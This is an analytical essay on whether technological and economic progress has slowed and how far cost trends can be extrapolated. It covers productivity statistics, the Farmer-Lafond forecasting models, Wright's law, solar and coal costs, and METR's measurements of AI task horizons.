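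The right calculation depends on the question. Absolute numbers matter to a parent, and by that measure the first period brought a much larger improvement. The percentage is more informative for judging whether medicine had become worse at solving problems, and by that measure medicine had barely slowed. So deBoer's list is good evidence that everyday life changed less after 1960, but much weaker evidence that invention slowed down. This still weakens the argument about computing, because if rich countries have already met many basic needs, equally rapid technical progress has less left to transform.

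The comparison also depends on how finely one sorts things. DeBoer counts a horse and a car as different things, but a 1960 telephone and a 2010 smartphone as one thing that people refined. He could as easily have grouped the horse and the car as "a way to get to town", which both the farmer of 1910 and the commuter of 1960 had, and counted a trip to the library and a search engine as different things. He also argues that the fifteen years from Sputnik to Apollo 17 achieved far more than the fifteen from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14. The Moon landings were a far greater feat, but his standard is lived experience, and they changed almost nobody's daily life.

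The list also covers only the United States. Globally, nearly one child in five died before the age of five in 1960, and about one in twenty in 2010. South Korean income per person rose more than tenfold over the same years. For most of humanity, the second half-century may well have brought the larger change. That change came mainly from vaccines, fertiliser, clean water, factories and electricity reaching people who had not had them before, and little of it came from computers.

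The comparison also depends on its dates. DeBoer's first period starts just before most American homes got electricity, and his second ends three years after the first iPhone. The Works in Progress essay *There was no great stagnation* (2022) reports that fourth-generation mobile networks covered 5 percent of the world's population in 2011 and 80 percent in 2022. Moving the periods to 1925–1975 and 1975–2025 would narrow the gap, because the first traveller would start in a country where about half the homes had electricity and the second would end by talking to an AI system. It would probably not close the gap, because penicillin, jet travel and the mass-market refrigerator would still fall in the first period, and American life expectancy in 2024 was about 79, hardly higher than in 2010.

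### Goods without a price

Many people who use a phone all day find it hard to believe that these were slow years, and some make a serious argument that the statistics must be wrong. Works in Progress gives the example of recorded music. Spending on it peaked in 2000, and listeners now have almost everything that was on sale then, and much more, for a fraction of the price. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, records this improvement as a decline. Wikipedia replaced an encyclopedia that cost $1,400, and reading it adds nothing to GDP.

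Statisticians correct for quality where they can. If a television costs 10 percent less than last year's and is 10 percent better by their model's estimate, they record a price fall of nearly 20 percent, which raises measured real output. This method works for products that people buy but not for free services, which have no price to adjust.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to value digital services directly by asking people how much money they would accept to give one up for a year. For some participants the offer was real. The typical answers were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $1,173 for streaming video. In a separate experiment in the Netherlands, the median participant wanted more than €500 to go without WhatsApp for a month.

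Works in Progress compares these amounts with Syverson's estimate that the slowdown since 2004 has cost a little over $9,000 per American per year. All the digital services together come to about $32,000, so free goods appear to make up for the loss more than three times over.

This comparison uses the total value of the services, $32,000, even though many Americans were already using search and email in 2004. Unmeasured gains can explain a slowdown only if they were larger after 2004 than before. The sum is also roughly what the median American earned in a year at the time, so it cannot be what people would actually have paid. When people are asked about giving something up, their income doesn't limit their answers. They would also name enormous amounts for running water or antibiotics, and GDP never counted that value either. Gordon once proposed a choice between keeping running water and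 indoor toilets with only the electronics of 2002, and having everything invented since but no running water or indoor toilet. He reported that audiences laughed because the answer was so obvious.

Facebook makes a cleaner test than search because all its value arose after it started in 2004. In a later paper, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues estimated that including that value would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. Labour productivity growth had slowed by about 1.5 percentage points. At the top of their range, offsetting that slowdown would take about fourteen services like Facebook.

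In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Syverson tested whether unmeasured gains from digital technology could explain the slowdown. If free digital goods were hiding growth, the countries that use the most digital technology should show the largest apparent slowdowns. But productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology they used or made. The output missing because of the US slowdown came to about $3 trillion a year by 2015, far more than published estimates of the internet's benefits. And if the industries that make and run digital technology had produced even a modest part of that missing output, their true growth would have been several times what the statistics recorded.

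In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices for computers and related equipment, which they accepted understate how much the equipment improved. The correction made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. America made more of its own computer hardware in 1995–2004 than it did later, so the official figures had missed more growth during the boom than after it.

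They also questioned whether free services belong in productivity at all. Someone who finds a recipe in ten seconds is using their own time better, but no business has become more efficient. This is a fair point about TFP but less persuasive about ways of living, which "transformation" also covers. Even on that broader measure, they judged the gains from free services too small to offset what people had lost through slower growth.

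The mismeasurement argument therefore shows that life in the digital decades was better than GDP suggests, but not that it was better than in the decades before when both are judged by the same generous standard. Works in Progress grants that growth "undoubtedly" slowed in other important areas, and few people on either side now deny that.

### Productivity through 2026

Gordon's figures stop in 2014 and deBoer's comparison in 2010, so neither can be used to judge whether AI has changed anything. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that American labour productivity had risen at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1 percent. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reported a few weeks later that the Commerce Department had raised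 its estimate of GDP growth in the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the productivity figure may be revised upward too.

An average over several years is a safer guide than a single quarter. US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This is a real recovery, but after several years of enormous investment in AI, growth is close to its average since 1947, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts at 2.1 percent.

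TFP has recovered less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has these averages for private nonfarm business, which covers less of the economy than Gordon's series:

| Period | TFP growth per year | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The last row includes the pandemic, when TFP rose by 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, according to the annual figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Syverson thinks the swing in labour productivity at that time was probably mostly spurious. When restaurants and hotels lay off staff, for instance, average output per hour goes up although no one is working any better. TFP growth then slowed from 1.6 percent in 2023 to 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, while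 AI was spreading.

Labour productivity can outpace TFP because it also rises when workers get more equipment. In 2025 labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent. The Bureau attributes 0.9 points of that to more capital per hour of work, 0.4 to a more skilled workforce and only 0.8 to TFP (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). A data centre full of expensive chips can raise output per hour substantially while doing little for TFP.

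Businesses also run their machines and staff harder in some years than in others, and ordinary TFP counts the extra effort as efficiency. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publish a version that also removes the effects of the business cycle, as explained by The Overshoot, an economics newsletter. In the bank's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use this version to examine the years since 2022. They find that investment has raised output per worker but has not brought the broader gains TFP is meant to measure, and they see no strong evidence yet of a new high-growth era. They are cautiously optimistic because the signals were just as mixed in the early 1990s, before the last boom.

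How much of the recent productivity growth is due to AI is disputed. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming published one of the few numerical estimates in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in November 2025. They surveyed workers about how much time generative AI saved them and put the answers into a standard model of production. They estimated that generative AI could have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent in total since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Over the same period, productivity grew about 1.9 percentage points more than its pre-pandemic trend implied. If the estimate is right, AI could account for roughly two thirds of that extra growth.

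The "up to" matters because the estimate relies on workers' own guesses about the time they save and assumes that the time goes into more work. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation. Employment hardly grew in 2025 while output held up, partly because companies were building data centres, which add a lot to GDP and need few workers. If so, spending on AI raised measured productivity, whether or not using AI helped anyone work better.

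The two accounts have different implications for TFP. A worker who gets more done with a cheap subscription raises it, but spending on buildings and chips mostly does not, because those count as capital. Weak TFP growth in 2025 therefore fits GSFM's account somewhat better, although the 0.8 percent figure is preliminary, and companies learning to use a new tool may put in effort that raises output only later. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, points out that software investment grew by 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024 and that the Bureau treats it as a proxy for AI adoption. It is a loose proxy, since half of that period came before ChatGPT.

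Hardly anyone who follows productivity statistics claims that they already show a break with the past. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* treats a productivity revival as possible. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, a speech she gave as president of the San Francisco Fed, calls the effect of AI on productivity growth uncertain.

### Record progress in computing, ordinary growth elsewhere

On this evidence, the second claim is true of computing but false of the economy. Nordhaus's halving times imply that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of around a hundred million between 1970 and 2006. Gordon's rates imply that American TFP rose by about 28 percent over the same 36 years. At the 1920–1970 rate, it would have nearly doubled.

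Nobody can tell from this how the economy would have done without computers. Growth from electricity, roads and plumbing may have been running out anyway, in which case computing kept growth from slowing further. Oliner and Sichel's estimate for the late 1990s suggests that computing added a good deal to growth for a while. But an advocate who argues this way no longer treats rapid progress in chips as itself the sign of an extraordinary age.

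If the cost of computation falls by another factor of a hundred million over the next few decades, and the economy responds as it did before, TFP will grow by under 1 percent a year and life will change about as much as it did between 1970 and 2006. Expecting more requires believing that the next round of progress will affect the economy differently from the last one. AI might do so if it can take over work that earlier computers left to people, but fifty years of falling computing costs are no evidence that it will.

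Slow growth in the recent past does not prove that growth will stay slow. An observer in 1900 with Gordon's figures for the previous decade would have seen nothing to suggest the rapid growth of the half-century after 1920, even though the electric motor and the petrol engine were already in use.

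## How far a technology trend can be extrapolated

The argument's third claim is that the trend will continue. American car production grew 859-fold in 23 years and then slowed sharply, but a single case cannot show how often trends fail. Several groups of researchers have run a better test, using the price records of many technologies. They made forecasts from various past dates, using only what people knew at the time, and measured the errors. They found that the price of an improving technology can be predicted usefully, but within a range that widens quickly as the forecast looks further ahead.

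### Forecasting from within the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then forecast each technology's costs as if from a past year, using only the latest six years of costs at that point and looking up to 20 years ahead. This procedure, known as hindcasting, gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

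Their forecasting rule works with the logarithm of the cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a constant step down. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n* is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. To make a forecast, one estimates μ from past changes and takes that many steps forward from today's cost. Suppose a product's cost fell from $100 to $60 over the past five years. The average step is ln(0.6)/5, or about −0.10, and the forecast for five years from now is another 40 percent fall, to $36.

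The more familiar way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of all the past costs. This method differs from a random walk in how it treats surprises. Suppose a product has been getting 10 percent cheaper each year and should cost $50 by now, but a shortage of materials has raised its price to $60. A forecaster using the fitted line treats the extra $10 as temporary and predicts $45 for next year. In a random walk, shocks accumulate and the price has no tendency to return to its old path, so a forecaster using that method starts from the actual price and predicts $54.

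A fitted trend line sometimes forecasts better than a random walk. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Expensive materials had raised the cost in the last few of those years, so their forecast for the following year was far below the latest figure. Solar panels became much cheaper soon afterwards. Across many technologies, however, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

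### How the errors grow

The random walk also gives a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. With *m* past yearly changes whose standard deviation is *K*, the error in the logarithm of the cost *t* years ahead has variance

K²(t + t²/m)

The *t* comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent, unpredictable shock with variance *K*², so over *t* years the variances add up to *tK*². If these shocks were the only source of error, a forecast four times as far ahead would typically be off by twice as much.

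The *t*²/*m* term comes from uncertainty about the trend itself. The forecaster estimates the drift from only *m* yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Any error in the estimate is added to the forecast every year, so after *t* years the resulting error is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large.

Future shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally when *t* equals *m*, meaning the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. With five past changes and a 20-year forecast, future shocks contribute 20 units of variance and the uncertain trend contributes 80. With 33 past changes, the uncertain trend contributes only 12. The formula also assumes that *K* is known. A forecaster who estimates *K* from the same data should multiply the expected squared error by (*m*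 − 1)/(*m* − 3), which doubles it for five past changes but adds only 7 percent for 33.

Farmer and Lafond used the formula to put the errors for all 53 technologies, from milk to transistors, on the same scale so that they could pool them. The errors grew with time much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. They explained this by proposing that shocks in neighbouring years are related. They changed the model so that a fraction θ of each year's shock recurs the next year, and found that θ = 0.63 fitted the errors best. With that value, a shock that raises the logarithm of the cost by 0.10 this year adds about 0.06 next year. Over long periods, this carry-over nearly doubles the variance.

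The value of 0.63 is partly a correction factor. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, and the estimate for solar panels was 0.05. They concluded that a single value for every technology was probably wrong in detail. The higher value may also compensate for other problems, such as trends that changed direction. It is still the better choice for a forecaster because it makes the stated uncertainty match the method's actual errors.

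### The solar forecast and what happened

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their data covered 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt.

With independent shocks, the variance for 2030 is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76. For the price not to fall at all, the logarithm would have to end up 1.7 above the forecast, which is 2.2 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 1.3 percent. With θ at 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 1.03, and 1.7 is then only 1.65 standard deviations. This gives the roughly 5 percent chance of no price fall that Farmer and Lafond reported. The same calculation for other years, with ranges of two standard deviations on either side, gives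 the following in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Median | Range, independent shocks | Range, correlated shocks | Chance of no fall since 2013, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.17–0.98 | $0.13–1.30 | 11% |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.07–0.83 | $0.05–1.27 | 7% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03–0.69 | $0.02–1.18 | 5% |

The chance that the price will not have fallen declines with time because the expected fall grows faster than the uncertainty. For comparison, if solar prices had scattered around a fixed line with a standard deviation of 0.15, the range for 2030 would have been $0.11 to $0.20. Anyone who extrapolates by drawing a line through a chart is likely to be overconfident in the same way, by expecting too narrow a range.

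Module prices have since fallen about twice as fast as the median forecast. They were about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, according to Human Progress, a website that reposted findings from an industry roadmap. After adjusting for US inflation of about a third since 2013, this is about $0.07 in the 2013 dollars used in the forecast. That price is near the bottom of the forecast range for correlated shocks and at the lower limit of the range for independent shocks.

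The comparison is rough because the prices come from different series. Even the long-run record in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources, the last of which covers panels sold in Europe. The comparison is also weaker evidence for the method than the thousands of hindcasts, which are a much better test, because a price would be likely to fall within a range whose top is 25 times its bottom.

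Part of the recent fall in prices may have little to do with technology. Human Progress attributes the steep drops of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and reports that prices rose by about a cent in 2025. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that factories could make 1,635 gigawatts of modules a year by the end of 2025, but only about 878 gigawatts of solar cells were produced that year. Some of that capacity was old and uncompetitive, but manufacturers with idle factories may still sell below cost, and prices can recover when weaker manufacturers close.

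A forecaster who expected prices to return to the 2013 trend would forecast $0.15 for 2030, about twice the present price. One who assumed a random walk from the present price, with the old drift, would forecast about $0.04. The glut is a reason to expect a price between these two, but the price record alone is not enough to determine how much of the fall will last.

### The same method applied to transistors

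Whether costs will fall is easier to forecast for computing than for many other technologies, but how far they will fall is harder. In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data on transistors, cost had a drift of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With correlated shocks, their formula gives a median fall of about 150-fold over ten years. The chance of no fall is negligible because the drift is large compared with the shocks, but the 95 percent range is a 15-fold to a 1,500-fold fall. Among the 53 technologies in the data, those that improved faster generally had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

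Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell only about eightfold between 2005 and 2015. This is not a strict test of the method, because the price of a computation differs from the price of a transistor, especially after chips stopped getting much faster. But it suggests that even the bottom of a very wide forecast range can be too optimistic when engineering conditions change.

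### Wright's law

Moore's law, in the general form that these researchers use, relates cost to time: a technology gets cheaper by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright proposed a different relationship in 1936, based on the cost of building aircraft. According to Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. As a formula,

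cost = B × x^(−w)

where *x* is cumulative production, *B* sets the starting level and *w* sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a *w* of 0.32 means a 20 percent fall per doubling. That is about the figure for solar panels in Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*. People who use Wright's law usually explain it as learning by doing, and they call its graph an experience curve.

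The two laws seem to have different practical consequences. A manufacturer can wait for costs to fall if they depend only on time, but if they depend on production, somebody has to make and buy the early, expensive units first.

Nagy and colleagues tested how well Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas would have forecast the costs of 62 technologies, using between 10 and 39 years of past data for each. One of the other formulas used annual production to represent economies of scale, another was Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the remaining two combined several causes. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind but somewhat worse over long periods. A formula that Nordhaus had proposed, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well. But its extra flexibility had let it fit chance variations in the past data, and it forecast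 so badly that they dropped it from the main comparison.

Forecast accuracy also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. How well computing costs can be forecast therefore depends less on the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law than on how erratic those costs have been.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, this time treating costs as a random walk. They used nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond but left out DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They supplied the true future production for each Wright's law forecast, a considerable advantage that no real forecaster would have. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two usually missed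 in the same direction by similar amounts.

The economist Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. If production grows exponentially and cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, cost also falls exponentially with time. In Lafond and colleagues' data for solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year and *w* was 0.380. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of the price, the same as the fall measured directly.

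Cumulative production also grows much more smoothly than annual production, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. An approximate formula derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that if production grows by 10 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. Because cumulative production grows so steadily, it tracks time closely, which makes it hard to tell from the data whether costs respond to production or to time.

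Moore's law and Wright's law would make different predictions if production stopped growing exponentially. Solar may soon provide an example. Jäger-Waldau reports that output grew by 29.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2025, but that forecasters expect it to stagnate or fall in 2026. Suppose that yearly installations stayed at their 2025 level of 697 gigawatts for ten years. Total capacity would rise from about 2,950 to 9,920 gigawatts, which is less than two doublings. Under Wright's law, with a 20 percent fall in price per doubling, the price would fall by about a third. Under Moore's law, with a drift of −0.10, it would fall by nearly two thirds.

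In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative transistor output grew by about 79 percent a year, while the price of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year. If learning from production caused the fall, the trend would continue only if people kept finding uses for vastly more transistors. If growth in cumulative output slowed to 20 percent a year, for example, the price would fall by only about 14 percent a year.

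Nobody has shown that higher production causes costs to fall. Cheaper goods sell better, so falling costs may instead cause higher production. Lafond and colleagues also cite other researchers who found substantial improvement in technologies whose production had hardly grown. They regard the correlation between production and costs as well established but the causal claim as unproven. This distinction matters most to governments that hope to make a technology cheaper by subsidising it.

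### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

The examples so far are all technologies that were already improving. Energy technologies have followed very different trends. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and by 2013 the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Nuclear power reached the market at around the same time, and its cost rose by a factor of two or three. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish it from a random walk with no drift.

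Few people in the 1950s could have guessed this from the technologies themselves, and experts forecast badly even much later. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A forecaster who looked at the previous few years of costs would at least have noticed that they were rising. This is a good argument for using past data about the technology in question, and against assuming that any advanced technology will follow the path of computing.

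The price of coal has no trend partly because people trade coal as a commodity. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, point out that traders could make easy profits if the price changed predictably. If everyone knew that coal would be much more expensive next year, they would buy and store it now, and the price would rise at once. The cost of building a power plant isn't constrained in this way, because it depends on what engineers know how to do.

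In the United States, the cost of building coal plants, per unit of capacity, fell from 1902 to 1970. It then rose until 1990, partly because plants had to control their pollution, before levelling off. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from nearly seventy years of decline would have been wrong about the direction of costs over the next twenty years.

The efficiency of coal plants stopped rising for different reasons. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. The American average rose more than tenfold over the next eighty years, reached 32–34 percent around 1960, and has stayed there since. Another tenfold rise was impossible, since no plant can get more energy out of coal than the coal contains. McNerney and colleagues put the thermodynamic limit for current designs at about 46 percent, but raising efficiency further would have added more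 to the cost of a plant than it saved in fuel. A forecaster could not have found either limit from the yearly efficiency figures without also knowing some physics and the price of steel pipes that could withstand hotter steam.

The price of coal has no downward trend, so the cost of coal power can't fall below the cost of its fuel. If engineers started making plants cheaper to build again, coal power would get cheaper for a while, but fuel would make up a growing share of its cost. Once a component has become cheap, the trend in its cost is therefore a poor guide to the total cost.

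### Which technologies have long records

Hindcasting shows how well a method would have worked on the technologies in the database, which are a biased selection. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excluded products abandoned sooner. Researchers who study experience curves are more likely to choose products that have them. Lafond and colleagues drew most of their series from such studies, and warned that these probably have "a strong sample bias".

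Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and corn, because the full record showed no significant improvement. A forecaster partway through one of those records might have seen costs fall for several years and expected them to keep falling. Leaving such cases out makes the method look more reliable at predicting continued progress than it would be for someone who does not yet know which technologies will keep improving.

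Most of the remaining technologies are also unlike computing. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53, many of them taken from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only four are electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. The trends for at least two of these, memory chips and hard disks, later weakened.

Long-range tests are especially scarce. A 20-year forecast based on six years of data needs a record of at least 26 years, and only nine of the 53 technologies have one. These are products that were made, sold and measured for over a quarter of a century. Even in this favourable group, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast over long horizons. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead but some evidence of this bias beyond that.

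These biases matter more for new inventions than for computing. Someone with a new invention, such as a battery that exists only in a laboratory, should not assume that it will follow the average path of 53 successes. Computing has already passed the same filters as the technologies in the database, because it has decades of measured improvement. The relevant question for computing is how often established trends break. The database contains some breaks, and although Farmer and Lafond did not model them separately, the resulting forecast errors are among those they used to calibrate their ranges. They also found that forecasts kept improving as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test with a reasonable number of technologies. If trends changed direction constantly, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

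Extrapolating over several generations has less support. Farmer and Lafond note that the evidence of superexponential growth in computing suggests that Moore's law holds, even approximately, only over spans of about 50 years or less. Acceleration could make a long-range forecast too low, and physical limits could make it too high. There is also almost no way to test a 50-year forecast against a 50-year record, because the record contains only one span of that length.

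### A price forecast is only about a price

All these methods forecast the cost of one unit of a product, which works best when the unit stays the same. A kilowatt-hour of electricity could do the same work in 1960 as it does now, but a television from 1960 is barely comparable with a modern one. The database contains both kinds of product, and correcting every series for quality would have taken more work than the researchers could manage. A falling price per transistor also doesn't show how much each extra transistor is worth to its owner.

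The result changes even with a small step from a component, the solar module, to a useful product, electricity. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They thought electricity from large solar plants typically cost about two thirds as much, which implies 2.3 cents in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports a global average of 4.4 cents for new large plants, or roughly 3 cents after adjusting for inflation since 2009. This is above Nagy and colleagues' forecast, though well within the error they had allowed for, while module prices ended up far below Farmer and Lafond's forecast.

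Panels are only part of the cost of a solar plant, which also needs land, frames, wiring, labour, a grid connection and borrowed money. Few of these get cheaper as quickly as panels do. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, panel prices fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, yet the average cost of solar electricity over a plant's lifetime rose slightly in 2025. Dardour and colleagues describe the cost of capital as a bigger constraint than technology in many markets, and the main one. They forecast further cost declines to 2035, but slower ones than in the past.

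A person who accepts all the statistical evidence can therefore give a median forecast for computing prices over the next decade, a range around it and a probability that prices will not fall at all. They can also check that similar ranges contained the right share of past outcomes. Most forecasters cannot offer this much. Such a forecast justifies planning for much cheaper computing, provided the plan also works if prices fall far more slowly than the median.

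The same evidence does not justify a forecast of how cheaper computing will change society. Making that forecast in the same way would require data on economic growth and daily life after dozens of past cases in which an important input became a hundred times cheaper, and no such database exists. *Technological knowledge progress*, a study of 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017, applied the same cost laws to whole countries and got mixed results. The formula based on current output implied that these countries would double their rate of progress in just over five years, while under Wright's law slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years.

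## Whether an exponential trend is about to flatten

Exponential growth in anything that has to fit on a finite planet eventually flattens into an S-curve, and people often raise this objection when someone extrapolates a trend. But a forecaster also needs to know when growth will level off and at what height, and people have often been wrong about both. The most active current dispute is about AI. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI capability might already have passed its turning point, and we can test their argument against the models released since then.

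### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the date of the inflection point, when *y* reaches half the ceiling. Long before that date, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the formula is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − t₀)), an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / *k*.

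Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))). Three doubling times before the inflection point, e^(k(t − t₀)) is 1/8 and the ratio is 8/9, so the S-curve is only 11 percent below the exponential. The gap is 3 percent at five doubling times before the inflection point, 20 percent at two, 33 percent at one and 50 percent at the inflection point. The gap always equals the share of the ceiling that *y* has reached.

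The percentage growth rate falls by the same proportion. Three doubling times before the inflection point, it has dropped by only a ninth, which is too little to detect in most data. The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Doubling *L* and moving *t*₀ one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so early data fit a curve that levels off soon at a low ceiling about as well as one that levels off later at a high ceiling.

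### Airspeed records

The aircraft speed record is a good example of a trend that ended. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes it as three or four generations of technology. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until they neared their limits, then switched to turbojets and later to engines that worked partly as ramjets, which use their forward speed to compress incoming air. Each generation followed its own S-curve, much as Kurzweil describes for computing.

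A German propeller aircraft set a speed record of 755 km/h in 1939, and an American jet reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, which is one doubling every 12 years. At that pace the record would now exceed 100,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. But the record of about 3,530 km/h that the SR-71 spy plane set in 1976 still stands.

Faster flight was already physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, had flown at twice that speed in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because it could not take off by itself. Alexander says nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next kind of engine. A succession of technologies can therefore stop because no one will pay for the next one, even when it is possible.

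### How METR measures the time horizon

Many AI tests report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Such a score has to flatten as it nears 100 percent, even if the model's ability keeps growing. METR's time horizon avoids this ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time they take a skilled person.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no such times, a researcher makes an estimate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the formula

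p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. This is also a logistic curve, but it relates success to task length and has nothing to do with whether progress over time will level off.

The same fit gives an 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β at 0.6, this is about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person about 70 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

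Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date, which gives the doubling time. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and compared the results:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

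The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The two columns differ mainly because the tasks changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line steeper. The 2019 row hardly differs because METR reused the old values for the oldest models instead of retesting them. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158.

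On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. On these figures, growth has not started to flatten.

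### What the horizon leaves out

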